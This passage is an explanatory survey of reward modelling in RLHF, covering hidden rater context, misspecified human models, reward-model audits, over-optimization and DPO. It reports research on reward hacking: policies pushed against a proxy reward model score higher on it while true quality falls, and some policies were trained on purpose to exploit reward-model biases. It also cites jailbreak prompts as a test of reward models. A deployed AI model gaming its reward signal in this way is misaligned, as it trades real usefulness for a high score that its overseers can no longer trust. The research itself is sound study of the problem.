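Wu cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that raters disagree for systematic reasons on over 30% of examples. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed.

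In one of their examples, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions. Poorer students badly need to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid program, while richer students would rather read something else. Suppose answer A omits the grant and answer B explains it. If 60% of users value A at 1 and B at 0, and 40% value B at 10 and A at 0, then A's mean value is 0.6 and B's is 4. But if everyone picks the answer they value more, A wins 60% of comparisons, so Bradley–Terry scores it ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 higher than B, and training on those scores teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out.

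Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general rule. If training compares all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, which is an option's average chance of beating the others:

BC(a) = average over b of P(a preferred to b).

The best-fitting scores make each option's predicted number of wins match its actual number. An option's predicted wins rise with its score, so the option with more wins must have the higher score.

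This makes the ranking depend on which answers the developer includes. Suppose we add an answer C that the majority ranks last and the minority ranks between B and A. A beats both B and C 60% of the time, for an average of 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%. The fit now puts B first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The majority also has a reason to lie, because claiming to prefer C to B would lower B's average to 40% and put A first again.

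Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fit still gives the same ranking as mean value if the hidden context adds independent random variation to every option, drawn from the same distribution with no unusual gaps. The grant example violates this condition because the users' values for A and B move together. Noise in users' choices can also bring the ranking closer to mean value. Users make more errors when their preference is weak, so the error rate gives some information about the preference's strength. If each user chose according to Bradley–Terry with β = 1, the majority would pick A only 73% of the time, while the minority would almost always pick B. A's share would fall to 44%, and B would rank first, as it does by mean value.

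Without such noise, no amount of comparison data can show which answer has the higher mean value. If the minority valued B at 1 instead of 10, every click would be the same, but B's mean value would be 0.4 and A should win. It is also difficult to learn how many kinds of rater there are. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of three or more answers, not just pairs.

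Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to make disagreement visible. In one version, the reward model gives each answer a mean μ and a spread σ, and predicts

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The share of variation in value that the answers themselves explained was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The method had detected the mixture without being told about it.

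The spread is useful for catching jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. A version that estimated a full distribution of values for each answer, and judged the answer by the bottom 1% of that distribution, reduced this to 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. This version still has an explicit choice model, which assumes that the two answers' values vary independently.

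### How errors in the formula reach the reward

A test can show that a choice formula is wrong without showing how large the error in the inferred reward will be. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a bias that changes a person's behavior only slightly can make the reward error arbitrarily large. They also prove that if the logarithm of the choice probabilities curves strongly enough as the reward changes, the reward error is at most proportional to the error in the human model.

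Bradley–Terry gives some intuition for both. Mistaking a 50% preference for a 51% preference changes the inferred reward gap by 0.04, while mistaking 99% for 99.99%, also an error of about one percentage point, doubles the gap from 4.6 to 9.2. When people almost always choose the same way, large changes in reward hardly affect their choices, so small errors about their choices cause large errors in the inferred reward. The required curvature is absent at these extremes.

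The kind of error in a choice model matters as well as its size. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study which errors still let inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a person's actions, find a reward with the right optimal behavior. The method tolerates a wrong β. More generally, someone who assumes Boltzmann-rational choice will recover the right optimal behavior as long as the person's most likely action in every situation is the best one, even if the actual probabilities differ greatly from the formula.

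The method does not tolerate some other errors, including wrong assumptions about how heavily the person discounts the future or how actions affect the world. If an observer mistakes an impatient person for a patient one, the person's choice of a small reward now over a large one later will look like evidence that they do not value the large one. Skalse and Abate's later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures how far the inferred reward can be from the true one and finds that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

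Their tolerance condition does not help in the light bulb example, where the rater's most likely choice is the answer with the wrong number. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a fit to pooled comparisons can rank options in the wrong order even when, in every pair, most feedback favors the option with the higher mean value.

### Why some assumption about people must stay

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) argues that a developer who finds the formula inadequate cannot infer what people want from their behavior alone, without any formula.

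Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behavior and includes every bias and mistake. An observer sees only the behavior. They assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more data would not help.

Many combinations of planner and reward produce the same behavior. The bulb rater may want correct numbers but have a planner that overlooks arithmetic. A flawless planner with a reward for doing exactly what this rater does would produce the same clicks, as would a planner that always does the worst thing, given the negative of that reward. A planner that ignores the reward and just contains the rater's behavior would also produce them. This last planner fits any reward function, so behavior alone cannot rule any out.

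A preference for simple explanations cannot eliminate the absurd combinations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any combination that fits the behavior must contain enough information to reproduce it, so its program cannot be much shorter than one for the behavior alone. The absurd combinations need only that program and a few fixed lines of code, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.

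The intended explanation is probably longer, because it also has to specify which of the rater's choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but do not prove it. Even if they are wrong, the intended explanation has a rival that is barely longer and gives exactly the same behavior. In this rival, the reward is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives.

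They conclude that the observer cannot learn from behavior alone how it relates to preferences, and so needs "normative assumptions" about that relationship. Asking people what they want does not remove the need for these assumptions, since their answers are also behavior, and the observer has to assume something about when those answers are honest and well informed.

The result is less damaging in practice because the "few fixed lines" depend on the programming language, and real learning algorithms do not search over all possible programs. Developers still need some assumption about people, but it can be much weaker than Boltzmann-rational choice. For example, if a developer assumes that a calculator makes raters more likely to choose what they want, and the bulb rater switches to A when given one, then the original click was probably a mistake.

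*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows that what an observer can infer about a person who is still learning what to choose, such as someone trying films of different genres, depends on what the observer assumes about that learning. If the observer assumes only that the person's average shortfall from the best option eventually vanishes, the observer can do nearly as well as the person by copying their latest choice. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much the person values each option, because someone who settles on thrillers doesn't show how much worse they found the comedies. If the observer instead assumes that the person's choices converge to the Boltzmann formula with a known β, the observer can also infer the sizes of the rewards from how often the person makes each choice, because the person's errors provide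 the missing information, as in the grant example.

### Learning the biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried replacing the formula with a neural network that learns the planner. They simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence moving through grid worlds, and trained the network to reproduce the simulated behavior.

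The method cannot work from behavior alone, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result. In one version, the researchers give the network the true rewards for some tasks, so that it can learn the planner from those tasks and use it to infer rewards in the others. This assumes that the person has the same biases in every task. The other version uses no known rewards but initializes the network as a nearly optimal planner, which assumes that people are not too far from rational.

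Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network is only an approximate planner, and the loss from replacing an exact planner with it was much larger than the gain from learning the bias. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend combining learning with what researchers already know about human biases. The learned planner is also harder to audit, since a developer can read an equation more easily than the weights of a network.

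### Dropping the single score

Another option is to predict only what people will choose and stop inferring what they want. Many alternatives to Bradley–Terry do not go this far. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) observes that methods for ranking longer lists, and even reward models with several dimensions, still reduce each answer to one number before making a decision, so they cannot represent a cycle either.

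Making a single-score model more powerful does not remove this limit. A reward model converts an answer into features and then converts the features into a score. Dong and colleagues prove that its excess error, beyond the unavoidable randomness in people's choices, is the sum of two parts. One comes from answers that have the same features, and the other from preferences that no set of scores can reproduce. If X and Z in the cycle at the start of this section have the same features, the model has to predict an even split between them, and the cycle is hidden. It becomes visible only when richer features separate X from Z.

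In tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgments of chatbot dialogues, richer features reduced the first part of the error and increased the second, and the total error was often lowest with moderately rich features. These tests measured how well scores fit pooled choices, so they do not show that reward models with fewer features produce better policies. The same limit applies to direct preference optimization.

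A general preference model avoids the limit by taking two answers and predicting which one people will prefer. Early versions had to compare every pair, which meant about 2,000 comparisons to rank 64 answers, while a reward model calculates 64 scores. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) reduces the computation by giving each answer a list of numbers and calculating preferences from these lists. In the simplest case, each answer is a point on a circle, and the log odds of preferring one to another depend on the sine of the angle between them. If X, Y and Z are 120 degrees apart and the sine is multiplied by 0.8, the log odds are 0.69 for each step around the circle, which gives the cycle of two-thirds preferences that no scores could match.

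The evidence that language models need this ability is weaker. The paper tested cyclic preferences on sets of 216 to 363 examples, which the researchers built from ratings of several qualities, for instance by comparing X with Y on honesty and Y with Z on helpfulness. These tests show that the model can represent intransitive choices, but nobody observed people making them.

Without scores, training can't maximize reward in the usual way. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, instead sets up a game in which two policies each produce an answer and the preference model gives the probability that people would prefer one to the other. The goal is a Nash equilibrium policy, which wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. In the cycle, this policy produces X, Y and Z one-third of the time each.

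Nash learning also removes an oddity of the Borda count. In the example with the added answer C, A beats each of B and C 60% of the time, so the equilibrium is A with or without C. But answer A still leaves out the Pell Grant. It wins because the preference model doesn't record how much the minority cares, and a 60% majority is enough to determine the equilibrium.

Nash learning therefore drops the single score but keeps a human model. It still assumes that each pair of answers has one fixed probability, regardless of who the rater is or how the page presents the answers. It also treats being preferred as the goal. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, it accepts people's choices as what they want, so a polished answer with the wrong number would win here too.

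### Making the choices fit the formula

Some developers keep Bradley–Terry although they know it is wrong. The reward-model paper *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) calls it a "smooth surrogate" for preferences that are partly intransitive. Before training, the team looks for cycles and near ties, then corrects or reduces the weight of comparisons that contradict a reward model aligned with human judgments. The paper reports 93% agreement with human judgments on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for human annotation alone. Correcting comparisons makes sense if the cycles come from careless clicks, but if they come from groups of raters who want different things, as with X, Y and Z, it removes information about one of the groups.

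Researchers can also change how raters choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, tests three ways of doing so: showing people the quantities that a preference model uses, such as the total reward in a clip, training them to follow a particular model, and rewording the question. All three significantly affected how closely people's choices matched the target model.

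The aim is to change how people express what they want without changing what they want. Success is hard to verify outside an experiment in which the researchers set the rewards, because either change would alter people's choices. Choices that match the model better also don't necessarily reflect better judgment. A rater trained to add up the rewards within a clip would prefer the car speeding toward a brick wall to the one that escapes with a scrape. The formula would then describe the rater's choice correctly, and a developer who used it would recover the reward, as long as the training had not also changed what the rater cared about.

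## Reward models as trained predictors of human verdicts

The Bradley–Terry model converts scores into choice probabilities. In RLHF, the scores come from the reward model, which developers usually build from a pretrained language model.

### From text to a score

A language model converts the text it has read into a long list of numbers, h. Its last layer then converts h into a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To make a reward model, developers replace this last layer with one that returns a single number. For a prompt x and an answer y, the score is

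r(x, y) = w·h(x, y),

which means multiplying each number in h by its own weight in w and adding up the results. Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT's reward model from a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights, because they found that training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

In reinforcement learning more broadly, a "reward model" can also be a function written by hand, and *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in this wider sense. Designers can reward a simulated walking robot by adding up terms for staying upright, moving forward and not wasting effort, but a network that scores answers in ordinary language has to learn such terms from the comparisons.

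Each comparison consists of a prompt, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Training reduces the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

averaged over all the comparisons. This is still the usual loss, and Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, use it unchanged.

Suppose the network scores B, the polished wrong answer to the light bulb question, one point above A, so that B's predicted chance of winning is 73%. If a rater picks B, the loss is 0.31, and if the rater picks A, it is 1.31. Each pick also pushes on the scores with a force equal to one minus the pick's predicted probability, so a pick of B pushes them apart with a force of 0.27 and a pick of A pushes them together with a force of 0.73. If 80% of raters pick B, the pushes cancel once the gap reaches the 1.39 calculated earlier.

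The formula therefore determines how large the gap should be, but not which features of the answers should produce it. The network could raise B's score for its length, its tidy paragraphs or its explanation of what a watt is. Which of these it rewards depends on the other comparisons, so correct arithmetic will raise the score only to the extent that raters check it. Careless ratings that favor neither side mostly shrink the gaps between scores, but the network learns raters' consistent mistakes in the same way as their real preferences.

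One way to give the network more information is to ask raters for their reasons. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a simulated off-road robot, collecting 350 route comparisons with tags such as "safe clearance" and "shorter path". Their small network has a second output that predicts the tags. Adding the learned reward to the ordinary task reward raised the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal from 67.5% to 77.5%, though this comparison covers only four layouts and doesn't isolate the effect of the tags. Reasons are also imperfect evidence about choices, since most of Wu's participants went along with a request to justify an answer they had rejected.

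### What the network brings from pretraining

A reward model starts with what its language model learned from text, and some of this still affects its scores. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score one-word answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer's model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "love", while the same developer's model built on Meta's Llama scored "freedom" highest.

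*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, used word lists from psychology to measure this difference. Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement ("success", "skills") higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships ("love", "friends") higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. The original language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words, even before developers trained them to follow instructions.

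To rule out differences in the preference data as the cause of the gap, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical comparisons and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then levelled off. In other runs, about 100,000 comparisons mostly removed it. But models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000, and a pair of models from another team still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000. That team's method is designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities, which may explain why the gap lasted.

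These experiments cover a few dimensions of value and mostly one-word answers. But they are good evidence that a reward model's scores depend on more than its raters' choices, since the raters were the same in both cases. Where the comparisons contain little information about a question, the scores can depend on the text the model was pretrained on.

### How often the predictions are right

Ouyang and colleagues tested their reward models on people whose choices were not in the training data. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4% for contractors in the training groups. The contractors who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

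A reward model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which two people agree, so matching that rate does not show that the model has reached the limit. If each rater independently picks the majority's answer with probability p, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², while a model that always predicts the majority's answer is right with probability p. If p is the same for every comparison, agreement of 72.6% gives p ≈ 84%. If raters are unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, no model can do better than 72.6%. Assuming that agreement and accuracy were measured on similar comparisons, InstructGPT's reward models could have been anywhere from 0 to 11 percentage points below the best possible accuracy.

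HH-RLHF is a dataset of human comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the company's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Oprea and Bâra trained ten language models to predict the choices in this dataset, and none reached 0.74 on ROC-AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The best score rose to 0.84 when Oprea and Bâra also gave the models the answer's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal. The text already contained most of this information, so the models had not been making full use of the text.

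Reward models can also be compared with people who had nothing to do with their training. Christian and colleagues tested ten models against 1.8 million comparisons from a website where visitors rank people, things and ideas from Wikipedia. The average correlation between the models' rankings and the visitors' was 0.29, which corresponds to agreement on about 65% of pairs. Two reward models agreed with each other on about 78%. Visitors ranked "Universe" first, but the models ranked it 320th on average. The visitors were not a representative sample, and they could see pictures and vote on personal taste, so the disagreement is not simply the models' error. It does show that a model that predicts one group's choices well may predict other people's choices poorly.

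### Formulas and networks compared

A developer could also write more of the human model by hand instead of having a network learn it. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz et al., 2019) compares these options in a driving simulation. A robot car has trucks ahead of it in the center and right lanes and a human driver behind it. Its best move is to merge left in front of the driver, who will slow down to make room. A robot that does not expect the driver to slow down will wait for the driver to pass.

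| Approach | What it assumes about the driver | Data needed | When the driver changed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | The driver maximizes a weighted sum of known features, such as distance to other cars, and knows the robot's plan | Little; it did well from the start | Usually kept working |
| Black box | Very little; a network predicts the driver's actions from examples | About ten times as much, including examples of good merges | Often predicted badly |
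| Model-free | Nothing; the robot learns directly which of its own actions pay off | Several orders of magnitude more, with worse results | Not tested |

The researchers had trained both models of the driver on examples of someone driving alone. The theory-of-mind model already contained a term for avoiding collisions, so it could predict that the driver would respond to the robot. The black-box network had no examples of a driver responding to anything, so the robot using it let the driver pass. Collecting more data while the robot drove did not help, because the robot never merged and the data therefore never showed how the driver would respond. The network matched the theory-of-mind model only when the researchers added data from a robot that already drove optimally.

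Swamy and colleagues then made the theory-of-mind model's assumptions wrong by giving the simulated driver blind spots, shorter foresight or an aggressive temperament. The model still did at least as well as the network, but partly by luck. It wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down, which led a shortsighted planner to attempt a merge that proved beneficial later. They expect a black-box model to do better in general if it gets enough of the right data. All the drivers were simulated, so the study cannot show which kind of error real people would cause.

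The usual reward model combines these approaches. It uses a formula to convert scores into predicted choices, while a network learns the features. It therefore shares the network's weakness on unfamiliar data, which matters because it is used to guide a policy toward answers that score higher than those in the reward model's training set.

The model that best predicts people also may not be the best one to train against. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, built eight models of highway drivers and six of people handing over an object. They trained robots against each model and tested them against separately trained versions of all the models for the same task. None of the standard measures of realism reliably identified the model that produced the best robot. Choosing a handover model by one common measure, the Fréchet distance between generated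 and real behavior, led to the worst model in every configuration.

Even in tests with one kind of rule-based driver, robots trained against that driver did worse than robots trained against five of the other simulated drivers, including a neural network that crashed in 63% of its own simulations. Jiang and colleagues suggest that difficult behavior may teach the robot to be robust, although drivers that accelerated at random were poor training partners. These models predict how people move rather than how they judge text, but by analogy, accuracy on held-out choices should not be the only test of whether a reward model is good enough to train a policy.

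### Auditing the network

Accuracy benchmarks are the most common audit of reward models. The first widely used one, RewardBench, measures how often a reward model gives the higher score to the answer known to be the better of two. RewardBench 2, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), requires a model to pick the best of four answers, and models score about 20 points lower on it on average. Malik and colleagues also found that a high score did not guarantee a good policy after reinforcement learning, particularly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models. Models that rank high on a benchmark can also differ greatly from one another. Nine of the ten models in Christian and colleagues' study were among the top twenty on RewardBench, yet the item they scored highest on the Wikipedia list ranged from "Unconditional love" to "Sports bra".

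Their own method is to search for the outputs that a reward model scores highest and lowest. For one-token answers, they could test every token in a model's vocabulary, about 128,000 for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma. This revealed patterns that benchmark designers would be unlikely to test for. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, even after the researchers accounted for how positive the words were. Some models gave very low scores to ordinary terms for minority groups, alongside slurs and words for violent crimes. The researchers suggest that these terms appear mostly in rejected answers in the training data, and that teaching a model to avoid harmful text therefore also taught it to avoid mentioning these groups.

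In the same search, some words scored well as answers to both the "best" and "worst" questions, and many scored badly on both, so these models do not treat the two as simple opposites. An exhaustive search is impossible for longer answers, so the researchers used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. Its best results were often ungrammatical strings of praise and emoji. The method finds extreme outputs but does not identify what caused them, and a policy that has to stay close to ordinary language may never produce them.

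Looking inside the network can help explain why a reward model prefers some responses. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list h as a combination of a few active "features" chosen from thousands, many of which correspond to something a person can recognize. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this to a reward model with about 7 billion weights. They found features that strongly affected the reward when changed, and used these to edit text so that it scored higher. But the features did not account for all the differences in reward, so the unexplained part could include an undesirable preference. Finding a feature also doesn't show whether the model learned it from the raters or from pretraining.

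One can audit the comparisons before training a reward model on them. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find how the two answers in a pair tend to differ, describes each difference in plain language, and measures how well it predicts which answer people chose. In seven datasets, a few of these descriptions accounted for most of what a black-box model could predict. Reddit users preferred jokes and informality, while the raters behind HH-RLHF disliked them. Users of LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, tended to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic answers. Relabeling the harmful examples in the LMArena dataset made the resulting model considerably safer without reducing its general performance.

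This is probably the most useful audit for a developer who still has the data, because it finds problems while they are still easy to fix. If the answers in a dataset never differ in some respect, however, the audit can't find a preference about it, and the reward model will still score answers that do differ. The audit also can't show why raters had a preference. A description such as "prefers organized explanations" could come from raters who benefit from the organization or from raters who, like the one in the bulb example, did not notice the wrong number.

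### Over-optimization

A reward model's errors matter more once a policy is trained against it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on comparisons the gold model had labeled, then optimized answers against the proxies. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

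They tried two kinds of optimization. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. The other was reinforcement learning. They measured distance d from the starting model as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The gold score then followed

R(d) = d(α − β·d) for best-of-n, and R(d) = d(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning,

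where α and β are constants fitted to the results, and β is not the rationality parameter. To see what the first formula implies, take α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gold score peaks at d = 2, where it is 1, and falls to 0.75 at d = 3. The first distance corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers and the second to picking the best of about 22,000, so the larger search finds an answer that the proxy likes more and the gold model likes less.

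Larger proxy models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. Penalizing movement away from the starting model did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that model, and had much the same effect as stopping training early. The experiment's obvious weakness is that the gold scores came from a network rather than from people, but Christian and colleagues note that later work has found the same pattern with human annotators.

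One response to over-optimization is to train several reward models and reward only the answers they all score highly. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that this reduces over-optimization without eliminating it, because the models often make the same errors. Groups of reward models that differed in their pretraining worked better than groups that differed only in their later training. This is consistent with Christian and colleagues' finding that pretraining has a lasting effect on the scores. But different pretraining cannot remove an error that all the models learned from the same raters. Researchers have also trained policies to exploit known reward-model biases, as test cases for audits.

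### After the reward model is discarded

Correcting a reward model does not change a policy that was already trained with the old version. The developer also has to retrain the policy, preferably from a copy saved before reinforcement learning began.

Deleting the reward model likewise leaves the policy's habits in place, and it removes the copy of the raters' tastes that is easiest to examine. Oprea and Bâra point out that a separate reward model can rank or filter new answers and that developers can audit it independently of the policy.

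Someone who has both the policy and its starting model may be able to reconstruct much of what was deleted. Under the ideal policy π described earlier, each answer's probability is proportional to π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/λ), where π₀ is the starting model and λ is the weight of the penalty. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = λ·log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + c(x),

where c(x) is an unknown constant for each prompt. In the earlier example with λ = 0.5, training made B sixteen times as likely as A, so the formula recovers the reward model's gap of 0.5 × ln 16 ≈ 1.39.

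Christian and colleagues tried a version of this calculation on real models. The plain ratio could be enormous for nonsense that neither model would write, so they gave more weight to tokens that at least one of the models was likely to produce. They then trained a small Gemma model to favor ten words about authority and compared it with the original. Of the scores they tried, the weighted one was the most sensitive to the change. Because they trained the model on examples, without a reward model, the test shows only that comparing two models can reveal a preference that training added. Recovering a deleted reward model would be harder, because practical training only approximates the ideal policy and the ratio reveals little about answers that neither model is likely to give.

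## Methods in which the three kinds overlap

Someone who has a policy and its starting model can partly reconstruct a deleted reward model. Developers can also rearrange the equation used for this reconstruction to train a policy without building a reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed how in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO, 2023), and both companies and open-source developers have adopted the method. In standard RLHF, the choice formula, the reward model and the policy are separate, but they are harder to tell apart in DPO, in training with language-model judges and in debate.

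### From rewards to probabilities

RLHF looks for the policy π that maximizes the average, over prompts x and the policy's own answers y, of

r(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

Here r is the reward and π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model before training on preferences. The second term penalizes moving away from π_ref, and β, written λ in earlier sections, is the strength of that penalty. This β is different from the rationality parameter, which DPO's users also write as β.

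To find the best policy, let Z(x) be the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer. Dividing by Z(x) gives a set of probabilities that add up to one:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the equation for recovering a deleted reward model, with its unknown constant for each prompt now written out:

r(x, y) = β·log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

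Substituting this for r in the quantity that RLHF maximizes gives β·log Z(x) − β·log(π(y|x) / π*(y|x)). The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second, averaged over the policy's answers, subtracts β times the KL divergence between π and π*. This divergence is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and both rewards contain the same β·log Z(x). It cancels, leaving

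P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(β·log(π*(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β·log(π*(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))).

DPO replaces π* with the policy it is training and adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices more probable under this formula. The loss is the same as a reward model's, except that β·log(π/π_ref), the policy's implicit reward, replaces the score.

Suppose again that 80% of raters prefer B, the polished wrong answer to the light bulb question. Before training, the policy is identical to the reference, so every implicit reward is zero and the formula predicts an even split. Training then makes B more likely relative to A until the implicit rewards differ by ln 4. With β = 0.5, B becomes 16 times as likely relative to A as it was before training, and with β = 0.1, about a million times. The predicted preference is 80% in both cases, so lowering β makes the same ratings change the policy much more,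 without any new assumption about the raters.

DPO keeps the explicit choice model in its loss function. It has no separate reward model, because the policy's probabilities, compared with those of the reference model, predict which response raters prefer. Training that improves these predictions therefore also changes what the policy writes. If the policy learned to represent its raters in some other way, that representation would be in the same weights.

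The method works well in practice. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion weights. People comparing summaries of Reddit posts preferred DPO's to those of a policy trained by reinforcement learning 58% of the time. However, the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training can lower the probability of both, provided the rejected one falls further. The lost probability then goes to answers that no rater compared.

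### One set of weights for two jobs

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, for any reward function, some policy has an implicit reward that predicts the same choices. Their proof allows the policy to have any probabilities, but a real policy can produce only those its weights allow. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that, under this limit, DPO picks from the implicit rewards the policy can express the one whose predictions are closest to people's choices, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data.

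The example has three answers, with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and a policy with a single adjustable weight θ. The policy's probabilities of producing the best, middle and worst answers are proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1, so all three are equally likely at θ = 0. The raters follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly and data is plentiful, but nearly all of the comparisons are between the middle answer and the worst.

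Training has to raise θ to predict those comparisons. If β is 1, θ settles near 1, where the policy gives the middle answer 67% of the time, the worst 24% and the best 9%. The average reward falls from 2 to about 1.85. A separate reward model with its own score for each answer would have learned the correct order from the same data, and reinforcement learning on its scores would have lowered θ.

A language model has billions of weights, so its conflicts should be much less stark. The general analysis also assumes a strong penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference. Still, Gopalan and colleagues report that DPO consistently matched held-out human preferences better with extra variables in the loss, which loosen the tie between the implicit reward and the policy. In their example, neither the raters nor the choice formula made a mistake, so an auditor who checked only those would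 find nothing wrong.

### How well a policy predicts verdicts

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) directly compared implicit rewards with separate reward models. They trained both kinds from each of six language models with 1 to 8 billion weights, using the same comparisons and loss. They then measured how often each kind gave the higher score to the preferred answer.

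| Trained on | Tested on | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New examples from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same test answers, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | New examples from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | Math from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

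The implicit reward did worse than a separate reward model when the wording changed but the subject did not. Razin and colleagues attribute this to how each calculates a score. The separate model uses h, the list of numbers that represents the whole answer, and two answers with the same meaning tend to have similar lists. The implicit reward adds up the log probabilities of particular tokens. Making "Yes" more likely as the first word of an answer takes probability away from other first words, including "Absolutely".

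They isolated the effect with prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement, where the preferred answers expressed agreement. Separate reward models and implicit rewards both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward models were still perfect, but the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly. On ordinary chat data, which is more varied, the implicit rewards trailed by only about six to eleven points.

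The implicit reward did better than the separate reward models when they were trained on chat data and tested on math and code, so "poor" in the title of Razin and colleagues' paper applies only to some changes in the data. They leave open why the implicit reward did better in this case.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) also found a gap between a reward model and a DPO policy built on the same language model. Given two answers, the reward model picked the right one 62.7% of the time and the DPO policy 55.4%. Given four, where guessing would score 25%, they scored 39.3% and 31.1%. The right answer is the one whose style suits the prompt, such as a precise legal definition or an explanation for teenagers. Language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, and people checked a fifth of the items, so the results measure sensitivity to requested styles more than the ability to predict human raters.

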